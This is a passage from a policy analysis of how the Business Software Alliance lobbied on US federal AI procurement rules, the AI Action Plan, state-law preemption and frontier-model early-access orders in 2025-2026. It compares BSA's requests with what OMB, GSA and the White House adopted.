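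| BSA's request in March 2025 | OMB's rules of April 2025 |
|---|---|
| One risk-based framework | One category, high-impact AI, in place of two, but still OMB's own list of practices |
| Only uses with the greatest effect on people's lives | Important decisions about individuals, but also health, safety and infrastructure such as dams |
| Simpler impact assessments | Assessments still required, covering purpose, data, likely effects and costs |
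| Priority for commercial products | An exemption for widely available commercial products with AI built in |
| Less demanding rules on testing | Vendors may do their own testing where appropriate |
| Warning before an agency stops using a system | Agencies must still stop high-impact uses that fail to comply |

The rules came closest to BSA's requests on purchasing. BSA later cited M-25-22 approvingly for exempting commercial products and letting vendors test their own systems. BSA got less than it wanted on risk, because the rules still listed dams among high-risk uses. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt the minimum practices, longer than either the 2023 draft or M-24-10 had allowed.

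In M-25-21, OMB went further than BSA had publicly asked by dropping M-24-10's separate duties to test rights-impacting systems for discrimination and to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. OMB still told agencies to protect civil rights and to offer people a way to appeal, but people who don't know AI was involved will find it hard to appeal against its mistakes.

### "Woke AI" and the government's contract terms

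Trump added a different kind of requirement in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI". It covered large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and set two "Unbiased AI Principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. A vendor that broke these terms would get "a reasonable period to cure" the fault. If the agency then ended the contract over the fault, the vendor would have to pay to decommission the model. BSA had asked for a chance to repair faults four months earlier, but had not asked for vendors to pay these costs.

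The Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on 11 December and required every new solicitation for a language model to include terms on compliance. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the information an agency had to collect would depend on the company's place in the supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer. BSA had long argued for that kind of distinction.

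The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, then tried to put these policies into a standard contract clause. It published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026 and allowed two weeks for comments. After companies asked for more time, it moved the deadline to 3 April, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). BSA (2026) commented on 1 April that the terms would make it harder to modernise federal technology. It asked for a larger exemption for commercial products, stronger intellectual property rights for contractors, and clarification of a ban on foreign AI.

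In June, GSA published a substantially revised draft that applied only to large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision followed heavy criticism from industry. BSA replied on 23 July with 18 pages of comments, signed by Shaundra Watson and Jessica Salmoraghi, its senior director for procurement. They said BSA shared the administration's goal of faster AI adoption but warned that the clause would "thwart" it.

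BSA did not ask GSA to abandon the unbiased AI principles. It wanted contractors to promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" to follow them, and it wanted the government to take final responsibility for the models it operates. It had three main objections to the draft:

- The clause told contractors to detect and reduce bias, while the neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering a model's answers.
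- Agencies could judge a model by tests they did not have to disclose unless they took action against the contractor, so a company would not know what standard to build to.
- Contractors would bear decommissioning costs after a judgement that BSA considered subjective and unpredictable.

BSA's objection to secret tests is persuasive, at least where a contract depends on the result. An agency could publish the method and the passing standard and still keep some questions private so that vendors can't train a model to pass them. BSA is also right that nobody can guarantee neutral answers from a system whose output varies and whose users may be trying to provoke biased ones.

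BSA's largest concern was who would have to comply. Many of its members build products on models they did not make, and under the clause they would have to pass its terms up to the model's developer. A small software company usually can't impose terms on its model supplier, and it may have no contract with the publisher of a free, downloadable model. Republican senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd raised a related concern about contractors' liability for AI subcontractors in a June letter to GSA.

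BSA proposed limiting the clause to model developers. That would shift most of the burden onto a few companies, including its own members OpenAI and Cohere. But in the same comments, BSA also asked GSA to drop the mandatory terms for developers and to have contractors disclose which models they use. If GSA accepted both requests, it would have few ways to enforce the clause.

BSA repeated several arguments from its 2025 letter in more detail. The clause required 30 days' written notice of a planned material change, which BSA said could delay security patches and leave government systems exposed. It proposed exempting emergency patches and announcing most other changes through ordinary release notes. It also opposed a duty to disclose whether a model had been modified to comply with foreign law, because the same feature in a global product often meets both American and foreign rules.

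In comments of 3 August, EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked GSA to remove the unbiased AI requirements, calling them ill-defined. These privacy advocates wanted more of the requirements deleted than the vendors did. The two sides disagreed more sharply about data. EPIC's coalition praised the revised draft for adding safeguards for government data and privacy, while BSA wanted contractors to be freer to improve their products using records of how agencies use them and, in some cases, the prompts and answers.

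In 2026, BSA and three other technology associations also asked the administration to reconsider labelling a major American AI company a "supply chain risk". The groups wrote in a statement published by TechNet that the designation had sent "a ripple of uncertainty through the broader industry", and asked officials to handle their concerns through established procurement procedures.

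## How did BSA respond to the AI Action Plan and the orders that followed?

On 12 March 2025, the day it wrote to Russell Vought, BSA sent the administration its ideas for the action plan that Executive Order 14179 required. Its five recommendations covered federal use of AI, research, international policy, skills and copyright (BSA, 2025). Mitchell (2025) reports in *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement* that BSA used the same comments to ask for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance". BSA said that different rules from each agency and all 50 states would confuse developers and adopters.

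In April, before the plan was ready, Trump signed an order on AI education for young Americans. Espinel called it "a welcome step to build an AI-ready workforce" in BSA's *AI in Education Exec Order Can Spur AI Adoption* (2025). Her short statement used the word "adoption" twice, and BSA was soon building its whole programme around adoption.

That programme, BSA's *US Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda* (2025), came out on 21 July, two days before the White House plan. Its three parts are talent and workforce, infrastructure and data, and governance. Brody (2025) reported in *BSA Releases AI Adoption Agenda* that BSA was worried by figures showing that only about 30 per cent of American workers used products like those its members sell. BSA argues that a country gains from AI when its businesses use it, even if the best models come from elsewhere. This is a reasonable view of economic growth,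 but BSA is also asking for help in finding customers for its members.

### What the Action Plan gave BSA

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. On most subjects it was close to what BSA had asked for.

| BSA's request in March | The Action Plan in July |
|---|---|
| Faster and more secure use of AI by agencies | Shared AI services, model contract language and easier purchasing |
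| More research money and a larger National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power | More research funding and an expanded Resource |
| Trade policy that helps American companies, with compatible rules and standards abroad | Work with allies on standards, exports and governance |
| Education and training for workers | AI skills programmes, money for retraining and study of the labour market |
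| Copyright law that allows AI training and protects AI-assisted work | No settlement of the question |

Espinel welcomed the plan that day as a roadmap "anchored on the adoption of technology". In BSA's *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025), she said the plan advanced key BSA recommendations on talent, including a skills curriculum and up-to-date workforce data. She also praised its support for energy and infrastructure, its changes to procurement, and the role it gave NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in developing standards and tests.

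The overlap between BSA's requests and the plan is weak evidence that BSA influenced it. Few people object to training workers, and other business groups had made similar requests. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, also wanted voluntary and harmonised standards, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*.

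Espinel's praise for NIST's role also omitted the plan's recommendation that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The edit would leave the framework in place, but BSA has its own guide to AI bias and might have been expected to comment on the change.

On 15 August, BSA published a topic-by-topic comparison of its agenda with the plan and concluded that the two aligned on key themes. Some of the matches are loose. Under governance, BSA's column has national privacy and cybersecurity frameworks and "risk-based AI governance", while the White House's has coordination between agencies and American leadership on global standards. An administration could do everything in the White House's column without placing any duty on a private company.

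BSA raised two differences below the table. It wanted a "more calibrated approach on export controls", so that national security controls would not hurt American companies abroad. It also repeated its call for federal laws on AI and privacy that would give businesses "clear and feasible responsibilities".

The comparison does not mention impact assessments, which had come first on BSA's 2024 agenda. Neither does BSA's July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, which sets out seven priorities for AI legislation. In the letter, BSA still treats decisions about "important life opportunities" as riskier than budget forecasting and still wants duties divided by a company's role, but it does not specify what a company making a high-risk tool would have to do. BSA has not disowned the older request, and in November 2026 its *Artificial Intelligence* page still featured a 2023 paper recommending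 impact assessments. But it had stopped recommending them to federal policymakers, at least in these two documents.

Copyright was the clearest gap between the March comments and the plan. BSA wanted the administration to support AI training as "fair use", the exception in American law that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It also wanted copyright for AI outputs that involve enough human creativity, and protection for software that contains such outputs. A BSA paper published eight days before the plan recommended voluntary ways for copyright owners to opt out of training. A White House plan could not have settled the matter, because courts decide whether a particular use is fair and only Congress can change the statute. Espinel did not mention copyright in her July statement.

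The administration's export policy was easier for BSA to support. A July 2025 order led to the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages of American technology to foreign buyers. Aaron Cooper asked for a "flexible and modular approach" (Kelley, 2025, *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Commends White House Engagement*). Most BSA members sell only one or two layers of such a package, such as business applications or security software, so a programme that let buyers combine parts would suit them better than one that accepted only complete bundles.

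The U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose full-stack packages between 1 April and 30 June 2026 (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Craig Albright welcomed the launch the same day and asked for "broad participation from technology leaders" (BSA, 2026).

### The December order against state laws

BSA was already complaining about conflicting state rules before the plan, but it was cautious about how to remove them. In June 2025 Congress was considering requiring states to accept a pause of up to ten years on their AI laws in order to receive broadband money. Albright said the proposal "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" in which states pass conflicting and unworkable laws (BSA (2025)). He said BSA supported national standards but did not say whether it supported the pause. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove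 the pause from the bill.

Trump then tried to get at state laws by executive order. The order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, used three main methods:

- **Litigation.** The attorney general was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws, and states that had them could lose some federal broadband funding. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
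- **Legislation.** White House advisers were to draft a proposal for a national framework that would displace conflicting state laws.

The order could not displace those laws by itself. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but that federal law has to come from Congress or from an agency using powers Congress has given it. Each of the three methods therefore depends on someone other than the president. A judge has to find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A state has to choose the money over its law, and the funding condition needs a basis in the statute that created the grant. Congress has to pass the proposal.

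Albright's response in BSA (2025) concentrated on the third method, legislation. He welcomed the "emphasis on setting a clear, consistent, and national approach" and the White House's plan to draft legislation. He said the best way to remove barriers was "through legislation grounded in areas of consensus". He did not mention the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

The phrase about consensus may be a polite criticism, since suing states is not a search for consensus, but Albright did not say so directly. The omission became more awkward when the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. BSA staff had welcomed the main parts of that law in 2024 and asked for amendments, whereas the lawsuit asked a court to strike it down.

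### "Preemption with Precision"

In *Preemption With Precision* on 21 January 2026, Albright wrote that BSA wanted any national rule Congress sets on a specific AI issue to displace state laws on that issue and leave other state laws alone. He said states have "a historic and critical role" in protecting their residents, and that their consumer protection, fraud and workplace laws could keep protecting them.

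Albright's example was safety rules for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. California had passed a law, Senate Bill 53, that requires developers of these models to assess safety, publish safety documents and report incidents, and New York had passed a similar one. Albright suggested that Congress could require developers of frontier models posing certain risks to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it, and could override the state laws. BSA was thus prepared to discuss mandatory duties for companies like OpenAI, one of its members, on a subject that Espinel's 2023 requests had barely addressed.

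The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March. According to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), it covers children, energy costs, intellectual property, censorship of lawful speech, skills, and a light federal approach to regulation. It asks Congress to override state AI laws that are unduly burdensome or inconsistent with federal policy. States could still enforce some general laws and control their own use of AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) notes that the White House declined to adopt detailed audit mandates or strict product liability.

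Espinel welcomed Trump's "leadership" in releasing the national AI legislative framework. In BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), she praised its attention to fraud prevention, workforce training, better tools for testing AI, and fair access to training data, a copyright issue that BSA was again publicly praising. She added that BSA had urged lawmakers to pursue "Preemption with Precision" as the best path to a durable, bipartisan law that left states some flexibility.

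BSA's principle differs from the administration's test, though she did not say so. Suppose Congress passed a law on frontier model safety and nothing else. Under BSA's principle, the federal law would displace California's, but Colorado's rules on discrimination would stand because Congress had not dealt with discrimination. Under the White House's test, Congress could also displace Colorado's rules as too burdensome, without writing any of its own. BSA's version is better for people who rely on state protections, but it sets no minimum for the federal rule, so even a weak national law on hiring tools would displace a strong state one.

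The states' main objection is that they would lose their protections without a federal scheme to replace them. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, made this argument to Congress in May 2025 when they opposed the proposed pause. The objection applies about as strongly to the March framework wherever it would displace a state law without a federal equivalent. It applies less to BSA's proposal, which requires Congress to act on an issue first. The National Conference of State Legislatures had also asked for "intergovernmental collaboration" on the Action Plan, and lawsuits against states are hard to describe as collaboration.

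BSA's July 2026 letter to the Senate committee kept the January principle, since it would preempt only "corresponding" state obligations, but it called for a national framework covering both the development and the use of AI. A broader federal law would correspond to more state law, so the two positions are consistent only if Congress writes real duties across both development and use.

### Thirty days' early access to frontier models

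Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dealt with AI that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Trump had been due to sign an earlier version two weeks before, but postponed the signing amid worries about overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access to new models.

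The signed version set up a process with several steps. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could

1. ask the government whether a model it was building would count,
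2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and
3. work with the government to choose those partners, so that they could strengthen critical infrastructure early.

The 30 days therefore end with the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for release to the public. Trump also ordered help for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, and a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

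Espinel's response that day, in BSA (2026), was among her warmest. She said the order "appropriately constructs a voluntary and phased approach" and welcomed a "structured and transparent process" for industry, government and security experts to work together. She supported giving defenders first access, and asked for similar partnerships with like-minded governments so that countries would not each build separate systems.

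"Voluntary", "phased" and "structured" are fair descriptions of the text. "Transparent" is harder to justify, because the test that decides which models are covered is classified and officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". There may be good security reasons for this, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers. But a company outside the process would have little way of knowing why a model was or wasn't covered.

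In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, written for Just Security, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) criticized the voluntary design from the other direction, arguing that the order created the framework for a workable system of regulation but failed to make it mandatory. The least careful or most hurried developers are the most likely to stay out, and the order gives officials no penalty to use against them.

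BSA's view of mandatory rules depended on the policy instrument. It praised a voluntary order in June, and in July told the Senate that safety measures for frontier models "may be appropriate" where the risk to national security was material. It wanted any such law to cover only models that both exceeded a high threshold of computing power and met a test for dangerous capability. Requiring both would exclude a smaller model that could help somebody build a weapon. BSA had conceded this weakness of computing thresholds in 2024.

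### How voluntary was it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the law and national security publication Lawfare, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

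Trump's order contains a narrow disclaimer, which states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's export powers. The government could keep the framework formally voluntary and still use other powers to stop a release. A developer that had watched this happen to Anthropic would have a strong reason to volunteer. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had already described the order in its subtitle as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

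On 9 September, BSA released its own framework for deciding who should get early access. *Cybersecurity Professionals First* calls for a voluntary partnership between government and industry to replace "ad hoc decisions by individual developers". The partnership would choose which systems need a phased release, then judge each applicant on its trustworthiness, its technical ability and the good it could do with access. It would have to explain refusals, say how long the early phase should last, and drop a system from the scheme once other systems had caught up. These sensible additions would supply some of the transparency that Espinel had already credited to Trump's order.

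The criteria would also favour many of BSA's members. An applicant does better if it secures widely used technology and if many organisations rely on its products. BSA also wants the new capabilities to reach the public through "security platforms that organizations already rely upon", and its members Cisco, Okta and Palo Alto Networks sell such products. This would benefit the public, because a large supplier can fix a flaw for thousands of customers at once. A rural hospital or a small team of open-source programmers would find it harder to qualify directly, although BSA asks the partnership to look at cost barriers and to support work on open-source software.

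BSA did not mention the export controls on Anthropic's models in this framework, and its silence does not establish what it thought of them.

### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal language (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The definition could matter more than the new name, because the scope of later rules may depend on it.

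Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

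BSA appears not to have responded publicly to the order or the accord. In late November, the newest policy news item on BSA's AI page was a 25 August statement about a California bill. *AI, Sovereignty, and Security* (Krishnamoorthy and Young, 2026), a BSA blog post about India published after the order, repeated the call for a voluntary partnership on frontier models. It used "artificial intelligence" throughout and did not mention the new term, which federal agencies must use but trade associations need not.
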